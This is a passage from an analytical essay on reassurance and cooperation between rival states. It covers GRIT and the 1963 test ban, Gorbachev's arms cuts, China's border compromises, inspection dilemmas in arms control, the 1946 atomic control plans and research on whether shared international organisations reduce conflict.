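In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy he called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. A state would announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule and invite its rival to reciprocate, without making the concession depend on a response. If the rival reciprocated, the next concession could be larger. The state would keep its ability to retaliate throughout.

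Events the following summer closely resembled a test of the idea. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. The next day the Soviet Union stopped opposing a plan to send UN observers to Yemen, and the United States then dropped its objection to full status for Hungary's delegation at the UN. On 15 June Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a direct communications link on 20 June, and on 5 August they and Britain signed the test ban treaty.

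The sociologist Amitai Etzioni described this sequence in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) as evidence that unilateral gestures can reduce tension and make negotiation possible. He also acknowledged that both sides gave up very little. The United States had carried out about twice as many tests as the Soviet Union and had plenty of data left to analyse. The Soviet bombers were probably going out of production anyway.

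According to the theory, gestures that gave up so little should not have persuaded anyone, which is one reason to doubt that they caused the treaty. Another is that Kennedy announced in the same speech that Khrushchev had already agreed to hold test ban talks in Moscow. Critics of Etzioni's account can also point to the missile crisis, which had frightened both leaders the previous October, and to Khrushchev's quarrel with China, which gave him a reason to improve relations with the West.

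The treaty also required little trust. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside its territory, and both could continue testing underground. In the first example, similar terms would raise the value of joining with an insincere rival from 0 to perhaps 5, because cheating would do so little harm. The state would then join if it put the probability that its rival is sincere at just over 0.2, and it already puts it at 0.4. Limiting the damage from betrayal can thus replace a gesture that requires sacrifice, but it makes the agreement weaker. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out most of their nuclear tests after the treaty.

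### Gorbachev's tanks

Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev also began with a gesture that required fairly little sacrifice. In August 1985 he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda and continued testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987.

Gorbachev's speech to the UN on 7 December 1988 was harder to dismiss. He announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, about a tenth of the total, without waiting for the West to cut anything. It would also withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and disband six tank divisions stationed there.

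Many American officials were still unconvinced. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the new national security adviser, said the Cold War was not over and suggested that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western alliance. The Soviet economy was in serious trouble, so even a hostile Soviet government might have wanted a smaller army and time to recover. If this raised from 0.2 to 0.6 the chance that an insincere state would make such cuts, an observer who first put the chance of sincerity at 0.4 would raise it only to 0.5, which is too low for the observer to join.

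The types of units Gorbachev cut were better evidence of sincerity than the size of the cuts. A government that only wanted to save money could have disbanded units far from the front. Gorbachev also withdrew units trained to cross rivers and land assault troops, which an army needs for a surprise attack on Western Europe but not for defending its own territory. If an observer who puts the probability of sincerity at 0.5 treats this withdrawal as a separate gesture, with the original probabilities of 0.9 that a sincere government would make it and 0.2 that an insincere one would, the estimate rises to 0.82.

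Later events were even stronger evidence that Soviet offers to cooperate were sincere. Soviet troops stayed in their barracks while the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, although a hostile Soviet government would have had strong reason to use them. In November 1990, the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe.

Kydd applies his model to Gorbachev's strategy, which fits the model much better than the summer of 1963 does. But by the end the Soviet Union had given up so much power that it was less of a threat whatever its intentions, so the case can't show how much the West was responding to sincerity and how much to weakness. The case is also a discouraging precedent for a state that wants to reassure its rival while remaining a competitor.

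### Americans and Chinese as an audience

Recent surveys suggest that reassurance between the United States and China would start from little trust. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted people to think about factors that scholars expect to ease the security dilemma, including trade, nuclear weapons and the difference between offensive and defensive arms, and about how each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat.

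Asking people to see a dispute through the rival's eyes can even make matters worse. In another pair of experiments, reported in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek found that people in both countries, especially the Chinese respondents, thought in ways consistent with the security dilemma. Taking the other side's perspective changed people's policy preferences, often towards escalation. It can backfire when people feel that the rival threatens their identity or goals. For instance, an American who imagines how Taiwan looks from Beijing might conclude that China will never compromise and that the United States should arm faster. In a monograph on Chinese and American patterns of judgement, Abbe (2026) also warns that perspective taking can amplify conflict.

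Experts and officials are not necessarily easier to reassure. *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) reports a December 2022 survey of 1,270 American foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme to build infrastructure abroad. All respondents read that China's foreign minister had called concerns about the programme overstated. Some also read one of three reasons for this claim, and all then rated the threat from 0 to 6.

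Reading that China was waiving and restructuring African debts lowered think tank researchers' threat ratings by 0.5 points. None of the reasons reassured policymakers, who were already the most worried group. An appeal to mutual gains lowered threat ratings by about half a point among both security specialists and East Asia specialists. But when the minister said it was only fair to let China invest as the United States does, policymakers and the public rated the threat about 0.23 points higher. Lin and Ralston suggest that people who don't see China as an equal may hear a demand for fairness as a challenge to American primacy.

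These effects are small, and reading one sentence about debt relief is much weaker evidence than watching a rival withdraw its tanks. However, officials judge gestures in groups, which may make them slower to change their minds. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), an experiment by Kertzer and three colleagues, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed it less in response to new information. In another experiment by Kertzer and colleagues, groups were just as prone as individuals to reactive devaluation, which means thinking less of an offer because an opponent made it.

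### Two audiences for one gesture

A leader who makes a sacrifice to show that his offer is sincere wants his rival to think the sacrifice was large and his own public to think it was small, but both usually hear the same speech. Suppose he tells voters that the equipment he dismantled was obsolete, and his rival concludes that an insincere state would have dismantled it with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2. The rival's estimate of the probability that the offer is sincere then rises only from 0.4 to 0.55, and it refuses to join the arrangement.

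Kennedy faced this problem when he needed the Senate to approve the test ban. To win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff and doubtful senators, he promised an active programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere and better detection of Soviet tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 in September 1963. Moscow could also read these promises, which made the treaty look like less of a sacrifice. Kennedy used a similar argument about American strength to defend his offer of a joint Moon landing.

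Opposition at home can also make an offer more credible, because it shows a rival that the leader is giving up political support to make it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, had been openly sceptical of unilateral cuts, and news of his retirement came out on the day of Gorbachev's UN speech. The official reason was his health, but Western governments had some reason to infer that Gorbachev was losing support within the army.

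A leader can also signal sincerity through what he tells his own public. Yoder and Haynes list publicly adopting a peaceful ideology among the ways to reassure a rival, provided the home audience would punish a leader who abandoned it. The Soviet government took a small step of this kind when it printed Kennedy's speech in its newspapers, which made it harder to tell Soviet readers that the Americans wanted only war. The signal was still weak, because a government that controls its newspapers can print the opposite the following week.

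Making concessions to a rival can become too politically damaging at home. Gorbachev's defence minister joined the attempt to overthrow him in August 1991. The immediate cause was a plan to give the Soviet republics more power, but many of the plotters also resented how much he had conceded abroad.

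## Why inspection and openness can threaten a regime

An agreement can endanger a government by letting foreigners see how it rules, as well as through the concessions it requires. A government worried about its hold on power may therefore refuse inspectors even when it is keeping its promises. But the same worry has made some governments more willing to settle disputes with other countries, as China did repeatedly.

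### China's concessions in bad years

*Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (Fravel, 2005) examines China's 23 territorial disputes after 1949. China offered substantial compromises in 17 of them and usually received less than half of the disputed land. It also settled 17 disputes, but these were not all ones in which it had offered a compromise. Britain and Portugal agreed to hand over Hong Kong and Macao without a compromise from China, while China's offers to India and Bhutan did not lead to settlements.

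| Type of dispute | Number | China offered a compromise | Settled by 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Land frontiers | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Offshore islands | 4 | 1 | 1 |

China offered compromises on its land frontiers mostly when its government was in trouble at home. By early 1959 rebels controlled most of Tibet outside the main towns and highways. China had put off Nepal's request for border talks in 1956, but by March 1960 it had preliminary agreements with Nepal and Burma, and in April it offered India a swap of claims. In 1962, during a famine that killed between 20 and 30 million people, more than 60,000 Kazakhs fled the Xinjiang region for the Soviet Union. China then opened talks with Mongolia, North Korea and Pakistan, all of which it had previously turned down. It made no new offers between the mid-1960s and the late 1980s. It compromised with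 the Soviet Union, Laos and Vietnam after the Tiananmen protests of 1989, and with three Central Asian states after separatist violence began in Xinjiang in the 1990s.

Suppose the Chinese government would lose 3 units of value by giving up a strip of mountain border, counting the land and the criticism at home. In return, the neighbour would seal its side of the border and refuse shelter to rebels. In a quiet year that help is worth 1 unit, so the government keeps its claim and waits. During a revolt the help is worth 5, so the trade leaves the government 2 units better off.

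China got such help from Nepal, which let Chinese troops carry out limited operations against Tibetan rebels on its soil, and from Kazakhstan, which sent suspected separatists back to China. These bargains kept the peace between governments partly by helping China repress people at home.

The same reasoning explains why China has never offered a compromise over Taiwan. The Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on national unification, so its loss from a concession might be 50 instead of 3, and no foreign help is worth that much. China might lose very little by conceding a small offshore island, but no rebels shelter there, so the other claimants have almost nothing to offer in exchange.

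Fravel acknowledges three compromises that his theory does not explain, including China's transfer of an island to North Vietnam in 1957 to help it against the United States. China also offered no compromises between 1966 and 1969, despite the chaos of the Cultural Revolution. He argues that China's leaders had created that chaos themselves and that the foreign ministry had largely stopped working. This is plausible, but needing a separate explanation for each awkward case weakens his theory.

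The main alternative explanation is that China wanted friends against the Soviet Union. This fits the first group of offers poorly, because China approached Burma and Nepal before Moscow withdrew its experts in July 1960. It fits 1962 better, as Fravel admits, though China also sought a settlement with the Soviet Union itself.

Trouble at home did not always make China peaceful. The government wanted a quiet frontier and was willing to bargain or fight for one. When India refused to hold unconditional talks in 1962, China attacked to force it to negotiate. *Power Shifts and Escalation* (Fravel 2007) attributes most of China's uses of force over territory to a decline in its bargaining power rather than to trouble at home.

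China's later conduct suggests that its incentive to compromise has weakened. In the twenty years after 2005 it settled none of the six remaining disputes, although riots broke out in Tibet in 2008 and in Xinjiang in 2009. A clash with Indian troops in June 2020 killed at least 24 soldiers, and in the same month China publicly claimed land in eastern Bhutan that had not come up in earlier border talks. Fravel had expected insecurity to matter less on these two borders, because the Chinese state was getting stronger there and needed less help from its neighbours.

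A government that is losing a technology race might accept a limit in return for trade, investment or recognition that steadies it at home. It would be much less willing if it had staked its legitimacy on the technology, as China's has on Taiwan. China was also militarily stronger than most of its neighbours, an advantage the loser of a race lacks, so they were unlikely to mistake its concessions for weakness.

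### Enough openness to catch cheating

Arms control is rare, even though states that limit their weapons together save the cost of building them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the problem is that inspectors may see much more than they came to check. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by allowing inspections.

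Suppose state B promises not to build a weapon and state A sends inspectors. Cheating gains B 6 if A misses it and costs B 4 if A detects it. With a chance of detection *p*, cheating is worth:

6(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 6 − 10*p*

B therefore keeps its promise only if *p* is at least 0.6. Keeping the deal is worth 10 to A. Attacking B would be worth 5 to A if B admitted no inspectors, but inspectors who look harder for the weapon also find more of B's military weaknesses. If this adds *rp* to the value of an attack, A keeps the deal only if 5 + *rp* is at most 10.

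| What inspectors learn besides compliance (*r*) | Lowest chance of detection that stops B cheating | Highest chance of detection that is safe for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little (5) | 60% | 100% | Many possible deals |
| More (7.5) | 60% | 67% | A narrow range of deals |
| A great deal (10) | 60% | 50% | No deal |

In the last row, any inspection strict enough to ensure B's compliance would also expose B's defences and tempt A to attack. B therefore refuses it, and A can't tell whether B is protecting those defences or hiding a weapon.

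Coe and Vaynman's own model runs over many periods, and a secret weapons programme in it has only some chance of success. An attack can be an invasion, a coup, sanctions or an arms build-up. Surprisingly, the model implies that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether B was complying. However tempting cheating was, B could open up until any cheating was certain to be detected.

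The two states can also agree without inspectors if A's spies and satellites give it a good enough chance of detection by themselves.

### Iraq, empty cupboards and missiles

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct UN inspectors until shortly before the American invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman draw on research by Gregory Koblentz to argue that inspections endangered Saddam Hussein himself. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had to enter them, but he also lived there. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

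On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Most senior American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. But Iraq did plan to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so the United States had good reason to demand very thorough inspections.

The second test covers the years between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships but never agreed on limits for armies or aircraft. The British Admiralty thought inspectors were unnecessary for ships, since nobody could build a battleship without others hearing of it. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspection, partly to hide how small its military stocks were. The First Lord of the Admiralty, who wrote of the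 "bareness of the cupboard", worried that France, a friendly country, might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

The two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles come closest to a controlled comparison. In the first, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections of their own factories. In the second, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed permanent access to one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

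This comparison is imperfect because Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds and had other reasons for wanting an agreement. A government can also cite the danger of spying when its real objection is to the limit itself. Officials on all sides clearly worried about what inspectors would see, but it is less clear that this worry decided the outcome each time.

### What a closed government fears politically

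According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders concluded during the missile talks that their armed forces resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Gorbachev could accept this exposure because it would embarrass the generals but hardly change the balance of power.

Stalin's government treated even harmless contact with foreigners as dangerous. In 1945, millions of Soviet soldiers had seen that ordinary Germans lived better than they did, contrary to what they had read in Soviet newspapers. In February 1947 the government banned marriages between Soviet citizens and foreigners. It also put two medical researchers, Nina Klyueva and Grigory Roskin, before a "court of honour" that year because a manuscript on their cancer treatment had reached the United States. The official who took it there went to prison as a spy. The treatment had no military value, but scientists who sought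 approval from colleagues abroad had a source of authority that the party did not control.

The Soviet government was wary of such exposure even when accepting it would bring aid. In July 1947 it withdrew from talks on the American aid for European recovery that became the Marshall Plan, after objecting to a joint review of each country's economy. Exposure was only part of the reason, since it also feared losing its hold on Eastern Europe. But the case suggests a limit to the bargains that Fravel describes, because China's neighbours could help its government without asking to see how it ruled.

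Military and political secrets need different protection. A sensor can check a missile without revealing its design, but it can't prevent inspectors from talking to drivers, translators and engineers. Coe and Vaynman point out that a neutral inspecting body could in principle protect both kinds of secrets by reporting only whether a state was complying. But the inspected government would have to believe that no rival had placed spies in that body, which is harder to believe after the inspections in Iraq.

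Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that political upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can also lead rivals to limit their weapons, because it makes them less sure what to expect of each other. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings may write them into a lightly monitored agreement, while those that had expected deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. Gorbachev's missile treaty looks like an example of such a risk.

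### The plans of 1946

The most ambitious attempt to put a weapon under international control, the effort to control atomic energy in the mid-1940s, would have exposed both kinds of secret. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) list seven proposals made between July 1944 and June 1946, and find that radical schemes could win broad support. The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. According to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025), the commission's task included eliminating atomic weapons under "effective safeguards".

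Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led the committee that prepared the American position, and David Lilienthal led its panel of advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. According to *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), their March 1946 report concluded that ordinary inspection and policing would not be enough. Making fuel for a power station involves many of the same steps as making material for a bomb. If governments ran the plants, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended.

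The report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should take over the world's uranium and thorium, from the mine onwards, and run every plant that could produce material for a bomb. States could still do safer work, such as medical research with radioactive isotopes. Any national uranium mine would break the agreement, so inspectors who found one would not have to establish its purpose. The authority would spread its plants among several countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would alert the others, which could fall back on the plants on theirs.

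President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme to the UN. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, calls it the first formal American proposal for international control of nuclear energy. Baruch kept most of the scheme but added "swift and sure" punishment for violators. On 14 June he told the commission that no state should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a simple ban.

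| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants | An international authority | An international authority | Each state |
| How others learn of cheating | Any national plant of this kind is a violation | The same, with wide rights of inspection | Each state polices itself under its own laws |
| Punishment | None specified; other states have time to respond | Penalties fixed in advance, with no veto | The Security Council, with the veto |
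| American bombs | The United States gives them up once controls are in place | The same | The United States destroys them within three months |

Baruch thought a treaty without penalties would be an empty promise. Acheson thought Baruch's additions would do no good and would almost certainly make the Soviet Union refuse. Other states could punish a great power for building atomic bombs only by going to war, and removing the veto would not make them more willing to do so. But Moscow saw the veto as its main protection in the United Nations, where the United States could usually count on a majority.

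Coe and Vaynman's reasoning implies that neither side's plan could have worked. Gromyko's plan required no outside inspectors at first, but the United States had very little ability to detect a secret Soviet bomb programme without them. The American plan would have made cheating much easier to recognise, but it would have left the Soviet Union extraordinarily exposed. Foreign geologists would have surveyed Soviet territory for uranium, and an international staff would have managed mines and factories there.

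The Soviet Union had much to hide in 1946. Its atomic project depended heavily on prison labour, rebels were fighting the government in Lithuania and western Ukraine, and a famine that the authorities concealed would kill about a million people by the end of 1947. In March 1947 Gromyko complained that the proposed controls would allow unlimited interference in a country's economic life. The mechanism Fravel describes could not help here, because the plan gave a troubled government almost nothing that would strengthen it at home.

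The United States might not have opened itself up either. In August 1946 Congress passed a law that barred sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. In a 1951 report, the CIA warned that thorough inspections would also expose sensitive American information.

### Who would have gone first

The United States had about nine atomic bombs in 1946, and the Soviet Union had none. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme and admit the surveyors before the United States gave up anything. If the plan then collapsed, the Americans would still have had their bombs, their factories and a map of Soviet uranium deposits. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which Soviet officials could also read, reassured Americans that the United States would keep its advantage if the plan failed during the transition.

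Gromyko's proposal required the Americans to take the risk of destroying their bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. The Americans would have lost less than it looks, since they would have kept the knowledge and factories needed to build more. But Truman told Baruch in July that the United States should not give up its weapon until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it.

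The two sides couldn't easily have moved step by step together. The Americans could have destroyed their bombs in front of witnesses, but the Soviets would have had to refrain from building any, and nobody could have verified that without the access that Moscow refused.

On 30 December 1946 the UN commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Five days before the vote, Soviet physicists had started up their first nuclear reactor in Moscow.

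### Whether Stalin would have accepted any plan

Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and months before anyone drafted the American plan. His spies had supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, so he knew the American monopoly could not last. Matthew Rendall, a co-author of the paper on superintelligence and war discussed earlier, studies the failure to control the bomb in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). In his summary, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, he writes that Truman was "only half persuaded" of the case for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it.

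Stalin would probably have refused any plan strict enough for Washington, and Baruch's additions probably made his refusal easier to defend in public. The Americans never tested this with a better offer, such as giving up part of their stockpile at the start or beginning with a few declared sites. In June 1947 the Soviet Union did propose periodic international inspection of declared facilities, which went further than Gromyko's first plan. But inspectors limited largely to declared sites would have had trouble finding a secret one, and the Soviet bomb programme continued throughout.

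Rendall's explanation focuses more on how people saw the danger than on the terms on offer. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity as a whole. By the time most of them recognised the threat, governments had built their defences around nuclear weapons, which made the weapons hard to give up. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before people know how harmful it will be. Rendall adds that deterrence appears to make major wars less frequent, so each generation can find it worthwhile to keep the bomb and leave most of the risk to later generations.

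This explanation is incomplete, because a clearer view of the danger did not make Soviet leaders more open. By July 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs, and few officials doubted how destructive a nuclear war would be. Yet when President Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other photograph its territory from the air, Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying.

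Satellites later let the superpowers photograph each other's territory without permission. Coe and Vaynman argue that this explains why they reached the first SALT agreements in 1972 after failing to agree on a missile freeze in 1964. By 1972 each side could count the other's launchers from orbit, so the Soviet government did not have to admit inspectors.

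## Whether rivals in shared institutions fight less

The United States and the Soviet Union helped found the United Nations in 1945 and the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, and they never went to war with each other. One pair of countries isn't enough to show whether shared membership contributed to this, so political scientists have compared thousands of pairs over many decades to see whether states that belong to more of the same organisations fight less.

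### Counting shared memberships

Immanuel Kant thought that democracy, trade, and international law and organisations could together support a lasting peace. Bruce Russett, John Oneal and David Davis tested all three in *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace* (1998), using pairs of states between 1950 and 1985 that were close enough or strong enough to fight. They measured conflict by militarised disputes, in which at least one state threatens, displays or uses force. Pairs that shared more organisations had fewer disputes, even after the researchers allowed for alliances, relative power, shared borders and economic growth.

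Using similar data, Erik Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer corrected for how long each pair of states had been at peace, and found instead that pairs sharing more organisations had more conflict. *Kantian Dynamics Revisited* (2016) reports that some studies find fewer disputes between such states, some find more and some find no relationship.

Small choices of method can reverse the result. In *Power Positions* (2006), Hafner-Burton and Montgomery tested the link between shared organisations and conflict in several ways, using 149,403 yearly records of pairs of states between 1885 and 1992. When they counted every year of a dispute, their estimates imply that ten more shared organisations go with about 16% higher odds of conflict. When they counted only the year in which a dispute began, ten more go with about 10% lower odds. This difference could arise if members start fewer disputes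 but take longer to end them, although disputes between 1950 and 2000 tended to be shorter when the two states shared more organisations.

*Disputes, democracies, and dependencies* raises a more basic objection. Neighbours fight more than distant states do, and disputes that share an attacker or target are not independent. If one state attacks an alliance of ten, for example, the data may show ten disputes with a single cause. Kant's three factors lose most of their statistical power once the analysis accounts for such links.

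Even a reliable average would combine strategic rivals with many pairs of states that have never seen each other as enemies. An organisation that reduces conflict between ordinary neighbours might have no effect on rivals.

### Organisations that can impose costs

A simple count also gives every organisation equal weight. The International Olive Council, which sets standards for olive oil, adds as much to the total as the United Nations does.

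In *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?* (2004), Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom found no significant effect on conflict when they treated all organisations as the same. After separating organisations by what they could do, they concluded that only those with real powers and cohesive members reduce conflict. Cohesion matters because divided members seldom agree to use the powers they have. This is discouraging for rivals, since a body that includes both of them and their allies is likely to be divided on the questions that could lead to war.

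Pevehouse and Russett (2006), in *Democratic International Governmental Organizations Promote Peace*, narrowed the original claim in a different way. They acknowledged that the evidence on organisations was less robust than the evidence on democracy and trade, and looked instead at organisations made up largely of democracies. They argued that such bodies make commitments more credible, help settle disputes and gradually change how members behave. This would probably not work as well between a democracy and a one-party state.

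Economic leverage may help keep states from fighting even where they lack shared values. Karreth (2018), in *The Economic Leverage of International Organizations in Interstate Disputes*, studied which claims and crises between states since 1946 led to the use of military force. Force was substantially less likely when organisations such as some development banks had high economic leverage over both states. His test is closer to the situation of rivals than the earlier ones because it covers only states that already had a dispute.

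Similar evidence comes from civil wars. According to an article from Oxford University Press (2018), about a third of more than 260 low-level armed conflicts since the Second World War grew into civil wars, and more ties to highly structured organisations reduced a country's risk of such escalation by up to half. When Indonesia responded violently to East Timor's demand for independence in the late 1990s, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank threatened and imposed sanctions, and the government gave way. Karreth and his co-author Jaroslav Tir have since studied how such organisations help bring about peace agreements in civil wars (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025).

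But Indonesia badly needed the IMF's money after the Asian financial crisis, whereas the United States is the largest shareholder in both lenders and China has little need for their loans. For a large economy, losing a loan is also a small penalty compared with the cost of a war, and in the earlier example even a moderate rise in that cost did not deter the declining state.

Organisations may have more influence over economic retaliation, which is a more likely response to a lost technology race than invasion. In *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, Mertens uses statistical tests to argue that a state hit by sanctions is less likely to retaliate if an international organisation has endorsed them. The endorsement makes the sanctions look more legitimate and suggests that other members may join in. This differs from the peace Kant had in mind, because the organisation helps one side deter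 the other from retaliating. It is also fairly uncommon, since organisations are involved in only about a quarter of sanctions.

Trade may not reduce conflict between rivals such as the United States and China. *Trade and War, Revisited* (Ito, 2025) finds that pairs of democracies with stronger trade ties have fewer militarised disputes, but China is not a democracy.

### Rank among the members

Hafner-Burton and Montgomery studied whether a state's position in the network of ties created by shared organisations affects conflict. They added up the memberships each state shared with every other state and called the total its prestige. They also sorted states into groups with similar patterns of membership. Two states that share few organisations with each other can fall into the same group if they share organisations with the same third countries.

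| Pair of states | Yearly chance of a militarised dispute | Change from an average pair |
|---|---|---|
| Average on every measure | 0.24% | |
| Equal prestige | 0.29% | +21% |
| Largest gap in prestige | 0.06% | −75% |
| Same group | 0.21% | −13% |
| Different groups, at least one of them large, and equal prestige | 0.40% | +66% |
| Same small group and largest gap in prestige | 0.04% | −83% |

The pairs at greatest risk are therefore states with similar prestige that belong to different institutional groups. The United States and China resemble such a pair, with 89 and 80 memberships in 2014, according to Mertens. Hafner-Burton and Montgomery suggest that a clear difference in prestige makes the outcome of a dispute easier to predict, so the two sides can settle it before either threatens force.

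The two kinds of research measure different things, so this finding does not necessarily contradict the evidence that states fight over low status. Prestige here is a count of shared memberships, which does not show whether a government feels respected. A very large gap will often separate a well-connected country such as France from a small or newly independent one, and two such states may have little to fight about. The researchers allowed for distance, military strength and great-power status, but these may not capture the whole difference. They also did not test what happens when an institution formally ranks one rival below another, as the naval ratio of 1922 did.

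### When the members were already calm

All these comparisons face a selection problem, because states choose which organisations to join. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of states. Half are calm, with a 2% chance of a dispute each year, and half are tense, with a 10% chance. Suppose also that 80% of the calm pairs join an organisation but only 20% of the tense pairs do, and that membership has no effect.

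The members are then 400 calm pairs, with 8 disputes a year, and 100 tense pairs, with 10. That is 18 disputes among 500 pairs, or 3.6%. The 500 pairs that stayed out have 42 disputes, or 8.4%, so membership appears to cut the risk by more than half.

| Who joins | True effect of membership | Risk among members | Risk among non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly calm pairs | None | 3.6% | 8.4% |
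| Mostly calm pairs | Halves the risk | 1.8% | 8.4% |
| Mostly tense pairs | None | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Mostly tense pairs | Halves the risk | 4.2% | 3.6% |

In the last row, the organisation prevents half of its members' disputes but still looks slightly harmful, because the pairs that joined were the most prone to disputes. Some organisations attract friendly states and others exist to manage quarrels, so selection could explain part of the disagreement among the studies.

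If researchers could tell which pairs of states were calm, they could find the true effect of membership by comparing calm members with calm non-members. They control for trade, alliances and past disputes, but they can't observe how two governments privately regard each other. In a preliminary test of the reverse effect, Russett, Oneal and Davis found that disputes made states less ready to join organisations together or remain in them. They saw peace and membership as reinforcing each other, in which case at least part of the statistical link runs from peace to membership.

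### Agreements that require little

Selection also affects compliance. Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in the early 1990s that states generally keep their treaties, and that most violations result from unclear wording or a lack of capacity, so help works better than punishment. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states keep most treaties because most treaties require little. They measure a treaty's depth by how far states depart from what they would have done without it.

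A state that would build 100 missiles without a cap gives up almost nothing by obeying a cap of 95, so its rivals don't need to threaten it. A cap of 40 would give it a strong reason to cheat, and its rivals would need to threaten a punishment that outweighs the gain from cheating. Perfect compliance with a cap of 95 is therefore no evidence that the state would obey a cap of 40.

Japan's conduct under the Washington treaty fits this argument. Japan kept to the battleship limits while it could not afford to exceed them, and left the treaty once it wanted a larger fleet.

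One reply is that shallow agreements can become deeper. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required no cuts in the chemicals that damage it. Two years later, governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main ones by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. But the Montreal agreement also penalized countries that stayed outside by restricting trade with them in these chemicals, as Downs and his co-authors would expect of deeper cooperation.

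Another reply is to separate the effect of a promise from the kind of state that makes it. Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted an IMF rule against restricting certain foreign payments imposed fewer restrictions. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that these governments were already the most likely to keep payments free, and found that most of the apparent effect disappeared once she allowed for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that had accepted the rule with similar ones that had not, and still found an effect. The rule probably did reduce restrictions, but by less than the raw difference in compliance. It also applied only to payments, and breaking it seldom threatens anyone's survival.

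Sara Mitchell and Paul Hensel (2007) studied compliance with agreements over land, sea and river claims, which are closer to the causes of war. They found that states were most likely to comply when an institution had given them a binding decision. But few governments agree in advance to accept such a decision unless they can tolerate losing, so the ones that go to court would probably be more likely to comply anyway.

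### What ends a rivalry

Case histories can help with the selection problem because they show whether the institution or the improvement in relations came first. Researchers disagree about what usually triggers the improvement.

In *How Rivalries End* (2013), Karen Rasler, William Thompson and Sumit Ganguly argue that rivals go on expecting the worst of each other until a shock, such as a lost war, an economic crisis or a change of government, gives their leaders a reason to think again. For the rivalry to end, the leaders must then revise what they expect of the other side, the other side must respond in kind, and both must keep reinforcing the new relationship. An outside power can also push them towards ending it.

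Other researchers put more weight on the gradual settlement of the issues that divide two states. Andrew Owsiak and Toby Rider (2013) found that neighbours were more likely to end a rivalry once they had settled their border. If Owsiak and Rider are right, an institution that helps to resolve an issue could start to end a rivalry, but if shocks matter more, it can mainly preserve a change that has already begun.

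### Coal and steel

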